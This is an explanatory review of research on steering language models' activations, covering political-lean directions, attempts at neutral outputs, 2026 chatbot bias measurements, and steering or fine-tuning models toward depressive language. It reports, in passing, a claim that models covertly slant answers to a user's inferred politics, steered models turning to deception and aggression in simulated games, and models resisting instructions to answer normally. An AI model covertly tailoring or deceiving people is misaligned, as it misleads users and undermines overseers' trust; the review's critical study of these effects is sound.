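Tam also steered the model on five questions with no explicit political content. Asked about the American Dream, the left-steered model described a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates on the treatment of Black Americans, and the right-steered model described an episode of a conservative podcast about liberty. Asked where to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. These contrasts suggest that a political edit can affect answers that a user would not think to check for slant.

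Tam reports that steering also markedly changed the answers to a third question, about the biggest challenge facing young people. The answers do differ, but the right-steered one lists affordable housing and jobs with a living wage, which are more familiar as themes of the left. She reports no effect for the remaining two questions, on cars and home energy. The two energy answers are nearly identical, but steering left produced a Honda CR-V as the car answer, while steering right produced a list headed by a Tesla and a Toyota Prius. That difference has no obvious partisan pattern.

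Tam infers from these five questions that the direction is active only when the subject is culturally loaded. Each question has only one pair of answers and no unsteered answer for comparison, so ordinary variation between completions could explain some of the contrasts. The inference is plausible, but testing it would require many more questions and repeated runs.

### Removing the direction

If the model's partisanship lay along a single direction, removing that direction should leave text without a partisan lean. This worked for Sanders, whom the ablated model simply identifies as a senator from Vermont and a presidential candidate. Its completion on the minimum wage mentions benefits and costs. But the ablated model still seems to take sides on several issues. It makes a conservative argument on Medicare for All and a liberal one on Obamacare. Tam also describes its completion on the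 Supreme Court as left-leaning, although the text in her table opposes adding seats.

Tam offers three possible reasons. The training data or the people who rated the model's answers may have given it a general lean to the left, spread through its weights, so that no single direction contains it. Partisanship may occupy several dimensions, and she removed only one. Or later layers may rebuild the signal from other information after the edit at layer 18. Only the last two reasons could explain the conservative answer on Medicare.

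Ablation may also have pushed outputs slightly to one side, as in the earlier toy model, because zero along the direction need not lie midway between the two parties' averages. Setting the component to the midpoint would avoid this, but it would not settle who decides what counts as neutral. Tam concludes that ablation weakens partisan content and does not guarantee neutrality. That is a fair reading of her results, but it fits poorly with the claim that the bias has been precisely located.

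### Does the model adapt to the user's party?

The title of Tam's paper refers to another of her claims, that a language model infers the user's political identity and slants its output to match. If so, two people with different politics would get different answers to the same question without knowing it.

Tam's experiments don't test whether an ordinary conversation ever moves the model along this direction. The direction comes from tweets by politicians, so it captures how the model represents the party of a text's author, or perhaps just the text's themes. No real or simulated users took part, and none of the 150 phrases contained clues about who was asking. Tam produced the shifts herself by editing the activations, so they show only that the direction can influence the output when someone intervenes. She cites earlier studies in which models' answers varied with cues about the user,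 but those studies don't connect the variation to this direction.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run on the same model. A researcher could ask the same questions after remarks that suggest a Republican or a Democratic user, and check whether the activations move along the direction and whether the answers change to match. The researcher could then ablate the direction to test whether the change in answers depends on it. If the answers still differed between the two users, the model would be adapting to them in some other way.

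## Can steering make a model politically neutral?

When Tam removed the partisan direction, the model still took sides on several issues. Other researchers have steered models to make them neutral or less biased, but they don't all define those goals the same way, so an edit can succeed by one definition and fail by another. The White House's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs US agencies to buy only language models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

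### Four meanings of neutral

If someone asks a chatbot whether the US should raise its minimum wage to $15 an hour, the model could decline to answer. That supports neither side, but it doesn't help the user, and a pattern of refusals can itself be slanted. For example, a model might refuse to write an essay for the increase but agree to write one against it, and a user who sees only the refusal could mistake it for neutrality.

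The model could instead give both sides, saying that a higher minimum wage raises pay for many workers and may put some of them out of work. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this reasonable pluralism. They warn that somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and that equal space can make a weak argument look as credible as a strong one. An answer that sets out both sides and then recommends the $15 minimum takes a left-leaning position, but it still passes a test that only checks whether both sides appear.

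Neutral can also mean being at the centre of a scale. If the scale runs from no increase to $15, recommending a smaller increase is near the middle. But this answer may contain no argument from either side, so it can fail the both-sides test. Fisher and colleagues argue that the centre isn't neutral either, because a moderate view is also a political position. The centre also differs between countries. Public health insurance for everyone is a left-wing proposal in the US, while many conservatives in Europe support it.

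A model might also count as neutral if it favours no party across many answers. For example, it could argue for the $15 minimum wage in one answer and for lower business taxes in the next. But someone who asks only about the minimum wage would still get a one-sided argument.

### Steering toward the centre of a scale

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, tried to steer models toward the political centre. They used the propositions of the Political Compass Test in English, Urdu and Punjabi, and two open models with about seven billion parameters each: Mistral 7B and a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It isn't clear which version of Mistral they steered, because the paper lists one without chat training in its method and one with chat training in its results.

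They turned the propositions into pairs of prompts with opposing positions and kept only the pairs whose sentence embeddings (lists of numbers representing a sentence's meaning) had a cosine similarity below 0.15. They intended this filter to guarantee a strong contrast, but it probably works against the purpose of contrastive pairs. A sentence for rent control and one against it share a subject, so their embeddings are usually similar. A similarity below 0.15 is more typical of sentences on different subjects, and a vector built from such pairs will partly reflect the difference in subject.

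Nadeem and colleagues recorded activations at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 because political differences were strongest in the middle of the network. At each layer, they fitted a logistic regression probe, which uses a weighted sum of the activations to estimate the probability of one pole of a political axis. They rescaled the probe's weights to length 1 and used them as that layer's steering vector. They made separate vectors for the economic and social axes and for each language.

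They then compared two ways of using the vectors. The single-layer method adds one layer's vector at that layer. The combined method averages the five vectors, giving more weight to layers where the probe separated the poles well, and adds the result at all five layers. Because additions to the residual stream accumulate, by layer 24 the combined method has added up to five times as much as the single-layer method at the same strength setting. A difference in their results could therefore come from the amount added rather than from combining the vectors.

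The main measure of bias was a count of keywords:

bias = (n₁ − n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of words in the answer from one pole's list, and n₂ is the number from the other's. On the economic axis, for example, the left list includes "inequality" and "regulation", and the right list includes "growth" and "competition". The score runs from −1 to 1, and an answer with no listed words gets 0.

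A score based on word lists is a poor test of neutrality. "Raising the minimum wage would reduce inequality and boost growth" has one word from each list and scores 0, although it argues for one side. "Employers should pay people enough to live on" has no listed words and also scores 0. Steering that makes answers vaguer could therefore lower the measured bias without making them more balanced. Nadeem and colleagues also defined success as a fall in the score's absolute value, so a change from 0.5 to −0.4 counts as an improvement of 0.1, even though the lean has reversed.

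They averaged the keyword measure with one based on sentiment and report these reductions in English.

| Method | Social axis | Economic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer vector | Under 5% | Up to 30%, at layer 16 |
| Combined vector | About 50% | Under 5% |

Elsewhere the paper gives a figure of up to 60 percent for the combined vector on social questions. Neither method worked well on both axes, and steering strengths above 1 reduced bias less.

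The paper's Urdu scores go beyond the range of the keyword measure, so they probably come from a separate classifier, which rated how far an answer agreed with a proposition on a scale from −10 to 10. After steering, Mistral's economic score went from 2.5 to 0 and its social score from 1.23 to 0.5. DeepSeek's economic score went from −1.0 to 0 and its social score from −1.23 to 0.2. All four starting scores were small, since moderate agreement counts as 5 on this scale, although Nadeem and colleagues describe Mistral as leaning heavily before steering.

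The two models started on opposite sides and both ended near zero, which is hard to explain by the method. Adding the vector at a fixed strength of 1, the only rule the paper describes, should push both models the same way. If the researchers reversed the sign for one model, they needed to know its lean in advance. If they used the same sign for both, the edit may have moved both scores toward zero by making the answers less definite.

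Nadeem and colleagues report that fluency stayed high in most conditions, though it fell for Punjabi answers on economics and for Mistral under the combined method. Their quality score is lower for repetitive or ungrammatical text and for answers of unsuitable length, but it doesn't measure whether an answer addresses the proposition. They acknowledge that keyword lists can miss subtle bias and that human evaluation is still needed. Without it, the changes steering produced in the models' vocabulary and some stance scores are weak evidence that the answers became neutral.

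### Features for neutrality

An older study, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), tried to steer the chat model Claude 3 Sonnet with a concept of neutrality itself. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and politics from a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features. They added each feature's direction to the residual stream at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test held up fairly well for all 29 features between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply beyond that range.

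To measure social bias, they used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes about nine characteristics, such as age, disability and religion. Strengthening either of two features tended to lower bias on all nine. The feature that responded to neutrality and impartiality also reduced the share of correct answers slightly, while the one that responded to multiple perspectives did not. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature cut bias about age by 17 percent and about disability by 7 percent, but the overall bias score fell by only about 3 percent.

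A feature's label did not reliably predict its effect. Moving a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent. Labels describe the texts in which a feature is active, and Anthropic notes that this description may not match the feature's effect on the output.

The researchers also tested a feature for political neutrality on multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. As they increased its strength, the share of anti-abortion answers rose from 32 to 50 percent, which they interpret as neutral. But each answer still picks a side, so the model is neutral only on average. If the questions had two options each, a model choosing at random would get the same result. The feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 24 percent.

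Fifty percent may not be the right target for every topic. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) reports that when the researchers used prompts instead of steering, a prompt describing mixed feelings about abortion produced 46.5 percent anti-abortion answers, while one describing a balanced view of immigration produced only 24.2 percent anti-immigration answers. A moderate person could reject most of the anti-immigration options if they were extreme, so the share depends on the wording of the questions as well as on the model's lean.

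Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) later reached a similar conclusion. They found that sparse autoencoders may help to identify a problematic reliance on demographics, but that steering with them was of "marginal utility for realistic tasks".

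### Pushing against a lean and removing it

Steering can cancel a model's political lean only if the push is as strong as the lean, and the lean varies by topic. Bigelow and colleagues found that each unit of steering adds a constant amount to the log-odds. Suppose an unsteered model argues for the left-leaning side in 88 percent of its answers on the minimum wage, 98 percent on healthcare and 50 percent on nuclear power. If so, a push to the right that lowers the minimum wage figure to 50 percent would lower healthcare only to about 87 percent, and would lower nuclear power from 50 to 12 percent.

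The average over the three topics is now almost exactly 50 percent, so the model favours neither side overall. But it is still far to the left on healthcare, and it now has a strong lean on nuclear power that it didn't have before. In real models, the same push also shifts the model's position more on some topics than on others, as it did in Kim and colleagues' essays, and the starting position varies with the language of the question.

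Ablation sets the activation's component along the political direction to zero, whatever its previous value, so removing a lean this way doesn't require knowing its size. A variant sets the component to the midpoint between the political poles instead. In *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) reduced gender bias with a projection-based steering method, which also works with the activation's component along a direction.

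However, the edit changes only the slant along that one direction. Suppose the slant of an answer on healthcare adds up from 2 units along one direction and 1 unit along another. Ablating the first direction leaves a slant of 1. A push of −3 along the first direction would bring the total to zero, but on a topic where the two parts are 2 and 0, the same push would produce a slant of −1. A counter-push can therefore offset the lean along the second direction without removing it, but only where the researcher has measured that lean.

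Ablation may also make it harder for a model to present both sides of a debate. To summarise the minimum wage debate fairly, a model has to give both left-leaning and right-leaning arguments, and its activations probably move along the political direction as it switches between them. Holding the activations at the midpoint for every token could make both arguments weaker or vaguer. That might suit someone who wants centrist answers, but not someone who wants the best case for each side.

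### How far do the chatbots of 2026 lean?

A developer who wants to correct a chatbot's political lean first has to measure it, and the measurements from 2026 differ widely. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, June 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six models answered more than two dozen political questions in no more than 30 words each. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

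| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab, a right-wing social media site) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93 percent of its answers. OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings.

The Post's test treats an answer as balanced if it gives both sides, which is difficult within its 30-word limit. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the test with fewer constraints. GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers was 62 percent without the word limit and 34 percent without any of the Post's instructions on length and style. It fell to 15.8 percent when questions on fringe positions, such as whether the US should conquer territory for its resources, were also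 dropped. For Claude the share fell from 38 percent to zero.

The author then had two AI models rescore the answers for any sign of preference, and 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left. But 81.1 percent of its answers had included arguments from both sides. So GPT-5.5 looks mostly neutral if neutrality means giving both sides, but mostly left-leaning if it means favouring neither side. The two judges came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the author was testing, although the OpenAI judge matched the Post's labels in 178 of 180 cases.

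Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested whether language models favour some parties over others. Before the Swedish election of September 2026, they gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a policy brief, on each of 107 propositions. Each task had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for a total of 148,302 prompts across the six models. An AI classifier scored the texts from 2 (entirely for the proposition) to −2 (entirely against), but a planned check by human coders was not yet complete.

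For 97 of the propositions, Bruinsma and colleagues compared each model's average score on the neutral prompts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were the nearest party to all six models, but no difference between parties remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. They conclude that no model clearly prefers a party. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), goes further than this, because the lack of a significant difference between parties doesn't show that a model is in the middle.

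The distances are also hard to interpret. The parties' positions are scored 1 or 2 for agreement and −1 or −2 for disagreement. A model that scored 0 on everything would be at a distance of 1 from every mild position and 2 from every strong one, so it would be nearest to the party with the mildest positions, even without agreeing with that party on anything.

A model may also favour no party overall but still write many one-sided texts, if it argues for whatever the prompt proposes. The neutral version of a prompt could ask for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites an argument in favour. For each of the 107 propositions, every model argued against the proposal in fewer than half of its texts. Excluding Grok, the models on average supported both a third legal gender (0.83) and the repeal of the Gender Recognition Act (0.79), proposals that appeal to opposing political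 camps.

The Post found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the most one-sided of its six models, while in the Swedish test the current ChatGPT model was the most balanced, with mostly neutral or ambivalent texts on 77 of the 107 propositions. Differences in version, language and topic may contribute to this contrast, but the Swedish texts also had far more room to present a second side.

Grok 4.3 was in both tests. It gave more left-only than right-only answers in the Post's test, but Bruinsma and colleagues found it more conservative than the other models on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored 1.22, while the other models averaged −0.03. These results are compatible because a model can lean left on most American questions and right on a few subjects. The Decoder notes that Grok's answer on trans rights in the Post's test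 was exclusively right-leaning. If a developer pushed Grok to the right to offset its left-only answers, its texts on migration and gender would probably move further from those of the other models.

Another way to measure neutrality is to ask people on both sides of an issue whether they approve of an answer. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues. On average, liberals approved of the default answers from GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini more than conservatives did, but this was not true of Grok's. The Gemini model was a different version from the one in the Post's test, but the result suggests that an answer can include both sides and still please one of them more.

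Answers with a short paragraph for each side did best. Approval from the two sides differed by less than 5 percent on average, and was less than 10 percent lower than people's approval of answers that took only their own side. Stray and colleagues produced these answers by instructing GPT-5.4 to write in that format, without editing its activations. Neither Nadeem and colleagues nor Anthropic asked people on opposing sides to judge their steered answers, so it is unknown whether steering can produce answers that both sides accept.

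## Can a model be steered toward depressive language?

Depressive language is text that expresses the thoughts and complaints typical of depression, such as hopelessness, self-blame, loss of interest and fatigue. Researchers have pushed models toward it by steering and by fine-tuning, and both methods changed the models' answers. However, most of the evidence comes from very short answers to direct questions.

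### What counts as depressive language

An invented pair of sentences illustrates the contrast:

- Choir starts again on Tuesday, but I'm worn out, I wouldn't enjoy it, and I'd only let the others down.
- Choir starts again on Tuesday, and I've had a good rest, I'll enjoy it, and the others need another alto.

The first sentence expresses fatigue, loss of interest and self-blame without using a word for sadness. "I cried after the last rehearsal because I'll miss everyone" is sad, but the writer still cares about the choir. "The hall is freezing and the conductor is rude" has negative sentiment because the writer judges the hall and the conductor unfavourably, but it isn't about the writer's own worth, energy or future.

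None of these sentences is enough for a diagnosis. A clinician considers how many symptoms a person has, how long they have lasted and how much they interfere with the person's life. Someone who is just tired could write the first sentence after a bad week, and someone with severe depression could write the second to reassure a friend.

The choir sentences differ in general mood as well as in symptoms, so steering with a difference-in-means vector built from many such pairs would also make the model more negative in general. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) defines its depression vector in Gemma-3-27B as the average for depression texts minus the average for emotionally positive texts, including people's descriptions of happy moments. The complaint about the cold hall would probably score as somewhat depressive along such a vector just because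 it isn't happy.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steers models by valence alone, which is how positive or negative a text is, using activations averaged over positive and negative passages. Researchers can compare a depression vector with a valence vector made this way. If both change the output in the same way, there is little reason to call the first one a depression vector.

### Symptoms as features

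Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, steered models toward individual symptoms of depression and of mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. They used twelve open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and report mainly on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

The researchers started from clinical lists of symptoms and removed those they thought did not suit a language model. They dropped slowed movement because it is physical, impaired attention because it is a faulty process rather than a thought, and sleep disturbance because models don't sleep. They also dropped apathy because they considered a lack of emotion normal in an AI system. They then paired each of the six remaining symptoms of depression with a symptom of mania.

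| Dimension | Depression | Mania |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Depressed mood | Manic mood |
| Self-view | Low self-esteem | Grandiosity |
| Bias | Negativity bias | Positivity bias |
| Morality | Guilt | Lack of remorse |
| Risk | Risk-aversion | Risk-seeking |
| Aggression | Self-harm | Hostility |

Loss of interest and fatigue have no features of their own in this scheme, although both are central to depressive language. The researchers asked the models about energy and motivation but counted the answers under mood.

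An ordinary sparse autoencoder finds its own features, and there is no guarantee that any of them will correspond to guilt. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a supervised version that reserves its first twelve features for the twelve symptoms. For each sentence, they averaged the activations over all tokens to get x, and the autoencoder then computed

z = ReLU(xW) and x̂ = zU

Here z lists how active each feature is, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training reduced total feature activity, the difference between x and x̂, and the errors in predicting a sentence's symptoms from the first twelve features. Row j of U is the steering direction for symptom j.

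Several language models wrote the training sentences. For each symptom, they produced sentences that expressed it, acknowledged it, analysed it or denied it, and only the first two kinds counted as examples of the symptom. "I don't blame myself for what happened" would not count as guilt, for example, even though it mentions blame. This should keep the guilt feature from responding to the topic alone. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then labelled the sentences independently, and the researchers kept only those in which both identified the intended symptom.

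The features identified the symptoms accurately, with F1 scores between 0.83 and 1.00 at the four layers tested. An F1 score of 1 means no false alarms and no misses. But language models wrote and labelled all the sentences, so the "guilt" feature represents guilt as those models write and label it.

### What the steered models wrote

To steer, Lee and colleagues changed the activation h for every generated token at four layers:

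h′ = h + λ(‖h‖ / ‖U_j‖)U_j

The double bars denote a vector's length, so at λ = 0.16, for example, the added vector is 16 percent as long as the activation. They tried values of λ from 0.08 to 0.64 in the Qwen and Llama models. For the later experiments, they chose the value that activated each feature most without causing degenerate output.

The researchers asked the models 30 questions, including "Are you generally sad and depressed?" and "How would you characterize your energy level?" As the steering strength rose, the matching symptom feature became more active in the answers, and the wording changed to match. The evidence is incomplete because the same autoencoder supplied both the steering directions and the scores, and no human raters checked the answers.

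The prompt also encouraged personal statements by telling the model that it was an AI agent "capable of subjective experience" and asking it to describe its experience and beliefs in a single sentence beginning with "I". Even without steering, this prompt might draw out more such statements than an ordinary chat would. Lee and colleagues say that their findings are not evidence that language models suffer or have mental disorders.

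They also used two simulations to test whether steering changed a model's choices. In the first, another model described a relationship or mental health problem, and the steered model chose whether to help, apologise, avoid the subject, tell a white lie or criticise. In the second, two models played a game in which they could cooperate or raid each other's coconuts. Steering toward negativity bias reduced helpful and cooperative choices and increased apology and avoidance, which is consistent with depression. But it also increased aggression and deception, which look more like general negativity.

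Guilt and depressed mood had similar effects on these choices. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign of specificity, because related symptoms should have related effects, but it could also mean that the two directions change the model in much the same way. They report the effects relative to the unsteered model, which never made some of the choices. They added a small constant to every score to avoid dividing by zero, so a few cases of a behaviour can appear as a very large relative increase.

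### Does one symptom set off others?

The experiments are based on the network theory of mental disorders, developed by Denny Borsboom, who co-wrote the paper. In this theory, the symptoms of a disorder cause each other. For example, criticism might make someone feel guilty, the guilt lowers their mood, the low mood makes them hopeless, and the hopelessness makes the guilt worse. This loop can continue long after the criticism has stopped. An older view is that a single underlying illness causes all the symptoms, as an infection causes both fever and a cough.

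To look for such loops, Lee and colleagues had each model answer the 30 questions in 50 rounds. The prompt for each question included the other 29 questions in random order, with the model's answers from the previous round. It left out the model's earlier answer to the current question so that the model couldn't copy it. The researchers steered the answers to four questions about a single symptom during the first 25 rounds, then stopped steering for the last 25.

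Steering one symptom of depression made the others more active too, but had much less effect on the symptoms of mania. Many of the symptoms remained active after the steering stopped. The models' answers changed in the same way and continued to express the related symptoms in the unsteered rounds.

The researchers then used a causal discovery algorithm to draw a network of the symptoms. Roughly, the algorithm draws an arrow from guilt to low mood if guilt in one round helps predict low mood in the next, after allowing for the other symptoms. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled versions of the data and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 70 percent of them. The resulting network had dense loops among the depression symptoms and among the mania symptoms, but few arrows between the two groups. They concluded that "network-theoretic computations of psychopathology may have emerged"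 in language models.

The experiment shows that steering one symptom can lead a model to express others. But the evidence that the loop lies inside the model is weaker. Once the steering stops, only the text of the earlier answers carries over from the steered rounds, because the model recomputes its activations for each prompt. A model that has to add to 29 gloomy first-person statements will probably write another gloomy one. Bigelow and colleagues' account, in which examples in a prompt shift the odds of a behaviour, predicts much the same thing.

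This could still matter in practice. A chat model's earlier replies become part of its input, so steering it briefly at the start of a conversation might affect its tone long after the steering ends.

The arrows between individual symptoms are less certain because the algorithm assumes that the researchers have measured every common cause, which Lee and colleagues admit is a strong assumption and often hard to justify. A general negative tone could be an unmeasured common cause, since it would increase guilt, low mood and low self-esteem together. The algorithm might then draw arrows between symptoms that don't affect each other. A shared cause of this kind resembles the older view of depression, in which one underlying condition produces all the symptoms.

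### Could the model be copying how people write about illness?

People who write about guilt often mention worthlessness and low mood in the same passage, and textbooks list these symptoms together. A language model trained on such writing would learn to produce them together even if no process inside it resembled an illness.

Lee and colleagues do not deny that the models match patterns in their training text, but they argue that the symptom network is the mechanism that produces this result. A related objection is that the model is just playing a depressed character. They reply that "persona" is too vague a term to test. In these replies, they do not identify a result that would distinguish a symptom network from copying.

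They do test a third explanation, that models simply try to keep their text coherent. They prepared two kinds of prompt containing earlier answers. In one, all 30 answers expressed a single symptom, and in the other, the answers expressed several related symptoms, with about the same total activation. They then told the model to respond normally, either with a plain order, by asking it to act like a normal AI agent, or by promising a reward for normal answers and a punishment for abnormal ones.

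The models followed these instructions less well when their earlier answers expressed several symptoms. In one example, a model with a single-symptom history said that it did not experience self-esteem. With several symptoms in its history, it described itself as "deserving of negative outcomes and unworthy of positive experience". Lee and colleagues argue that if coherence were the explanation, the single-symptom prompts should have been harder to override because they are more coherent. Those prompts were in fact harder to override in most of the models with fewer than four billion parameters. The larger models followed the instructions better overall, but the gap between the two kinds of prompt was wider.

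It's questionable whether the single-symptom prompts are more coherent. They contain answers that express guilt even when the question is about energy levels or problem-solving. In the other prompts, the answer about energy can describe low energy, and the answer about problem-solving can describe a lack of confidence, which is closer to how a real person with depression might write. A larger model may be better at recognising this kind of writing and therefore more likely to continue in the same voice. This would explain why the gap grows with model size, even if the model has no symptom network.

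The source of the earlier answers also suggests an effect of the text. Three of the larger models wrote them and all twelve models then read the same set, so at least nine models resisted correction after reading answers that other models had written. A better test would use symptoms that clinicians find linked in patients but that people seldom write about together. If steering one symptom still produced the other, copying would be a less likely explanation.

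### Steering the answers to a questionnaire

Onysk and Huys (2025), in *Internal narratives parameterise affective states*, used text written by people instead of synthetic sentences. They asked 704 participants, whose depression scores were moderate on average, to write about every symptom on the nine-item PHQ-9 except thoughts of death or self-harm. The participants also completed the standard questionnaire, so the researchers could compare each written answer with a score.

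The researchers first tested whether Gemma-2-9B could predict participants' PHQ-9 scores without steering. They gave the model a participant's written answer about one symptom and had it choose one of the four PHQ-9 responses. The model's scores correlated with the participants' own at between 0.56 and 0.78, depending on the symptom. The model tended to score people without a symptom too high and people with severe symptoms too low.

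They then trained a supervised sparse autoencoder that predicts all nine PHQ-9 items from the model's activations. Its design is similar to that of Lee and colleagues, but the labels come from participants' own questionnaires. The autoencoder computes the predicted scores q from its features s:

q = Ws + b

To make one item more severe, Onysk and Huys looked for a change in the features, Δs, that satisfies

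WΔs = (0, …, 1, …, 0)

The target change is 1 for the chosen item, such as fatigue, and 0 for the other eight, whose predictions must stay the same. The scores are standardised, so a change of 1 means one standard deviation. Many changes to the features could meet this requirement, and the method uses the one with the smallest total size, which tends to alter only a few of them.

The researchers converted the altered features back into an activation and pushed the model toward that activation at the last position before it chose an answer. They then compared the model's expected score with and without the push. The expected score is the average of the scores 0 to 3, weighted by their probabilities.

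Onysk and Huys report that they could steer the model's answers to most of the questions in both directions, though the strength of the effect varied. They chart the results for each question but don't state in the text which questions failed or how large the effects were. The chart shows Cohen's d, which is the average change divided by a standard deviation. Their description suggests that they used the standard deviation of the changes themselves, in which case a tiny but very consistent change can have a large d. If steering raised every participant's expected score by between 0.04 and 0.06, d would be around 5 or higher, although the model might still choose the same answer for everyone.

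The edit may also change more than the symptom. The target activation is a reconstruction that combines two positions in the prompt, so it would differ from the model's current activation even if Δs were zero. Running the edit with Δs set to zero would show how much of the effect comes from this difference.

The results also don't show that steering can change one symptom alone. The equation guarantees that only one of the autoencoder's predictions changes, but the model's answers about other symptoms could still change. To test this, researchers would have to apply the fatigue edit and then ask the model about guilt, sleep and the other symptoms. Onysk and Huys acknowledge that they can't tell how specific their features are. There is some reason to expect overlap, because a participant's written answer about one symptom also helped the model predict the others.

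The second study, with 553 participants, changed people's moods instead of steering a model. Participants listened to cheerful or gloomy diary entries and then wrote a continuation. The autoencoder gave higher depressed-mood scores to continuations of gloomy entries, and participants whose continuations scored higher also reported a larger fall in happiness. This suggests that the autoencoder can measure depressive language in longer passages. However, the diary entries represented two extremes, so the study provides little evidence about smaller differences.

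*Navigating through the hidden embedding space* (2025) also steers a model that completes a depression questionnaire, to estimate people's answers more accurately from their posts. Like Onysk and Huys, it changes how a model scores someone else's text. A model might respond to such steering without writing depressive text itself.

### Training a model to choose the depressive option

The effects of fine-tuning last without further editing of activations. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct on 1,000 everyday situations. Each situation came with two healthy responses and two depressive ones. The model answered with the number of one response, and training rewarded only the number of a depressive response. Another model wrote the situations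 and responses based on official diagnostic criteria. The criteria included loss of interest and fatigue, which the features of Lee and colleagues do not represent separately. For comparison, Milano and Marocco also trained healthy versions of both models to choose the healthy responses.

The models then completed phrases from a psychological test with a single word. After "I feel", the healthy version gave "grateful" a probability of 40 percent. The depressive version's most likely words were "tired" at 8 percent, "sad" at 5 percent and "nothing" at 4 percent.

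They report large effects, with a Cohen's d of 1.28 for Llama and 1.43 for Qwen. These figures are easy to misread as measures of how depressive the models became. They are based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of word probabilities differ:

KL = Σ P_healthy(w) ln[P_healthy(w) / P_depressive(w)]

The sum is over the possible next words w, and is 0 if the two models give every word the same probability. Suppose the healthy model completes "I feel" with "fine" 80 percent of the time and "tired" 20 percent of the time, and the depressive model does the reverse. The divergence is then 0.83. It would be the same if the second word were "hungry" instead of "tired", because the divergence depends only on the words' probabilities and not on their meanings.

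Milano and Marocco computed the divergence for ten phrases about the self and other people and for ten factual phrases, such as "The capital of France is". The averages were as follows.

| Type of phrase | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Self and other people | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| Facts | 0.50 | 0.35 |

For Llama, the two averages differ by 0.38. The confidence intervals in the paper imply a typical spread of about 0.29, and 0.38 divided by 0.29 is roughly the reported Cohen's d of 1.28. The same calculation works for Qwen, so d measures how much more fine-tuning affected the personal phrases than the factual ones. The factual phrases changed too, and in Llama their average divergence was more than half that of the personal phrases.

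The comparison also uses the healthy fine-tuned model instead of the original model, so some of the divergence could come from training the healthy model to be unusually positive. Its preference for "grateful" suggests this.

The results on clinical questionnaires are more informative. The table shows the average probability that four versions of the Qwen model assigned to answers indicating depression or paranoia.

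| Training | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressive responses | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Negative responses of any kind | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Random responses | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Training on general negativity raised the depression score almost as much as training on depressive responses, and the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap. A high score on a depression questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a model has become depressive rather than generally negative. The paranoia questionnaire distinguishes the two models much better, because the model trained on general negativity scored high on that questionnaire too.

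Steering researchers could use the same control. Lee and colleagues compare depression mainly with mania, but several of the mania symptoms, such as grandiosity and positivity bias, are positive. A vector for general negativity could therefore separate many depression symptoms from the mania symptoms. Comparing depression with paranoia, or steering with a general valence vector, would be a harder test.

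In the fine-tuning experiment, Milano and Marocco trained the models to produce only numbers, yet the models' choice of words also changed. This suggests that the models connect depressive choices with depressive language. Steering can't show this because the edit acts directly on every word the model generates.

That connection may be less surprising than it seems, because the responses were also text. One declines a party invitation because the speaker would "just bring everyone down anyway". By learning to choose such responses, the model learned to favour depressive sentences, even though it didn't have to write them. Milano and Marocco didn't examine the models' activations, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning moved those activations in directions similar to the symptom directions that Lee and colleagues found.

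### Conversation, human judgement and severity

None of these studies evaluated steered models in open conversation, where a user might change the subject, disagree or ask for practical help. Lee and colleagues had models exchange messages in their simulations, but analysed the models' choices rather than what they wrote. It would be useful to know whether a model steered toward guilt also expresses it in a recipe or an email, or only when someone asks how it feels.

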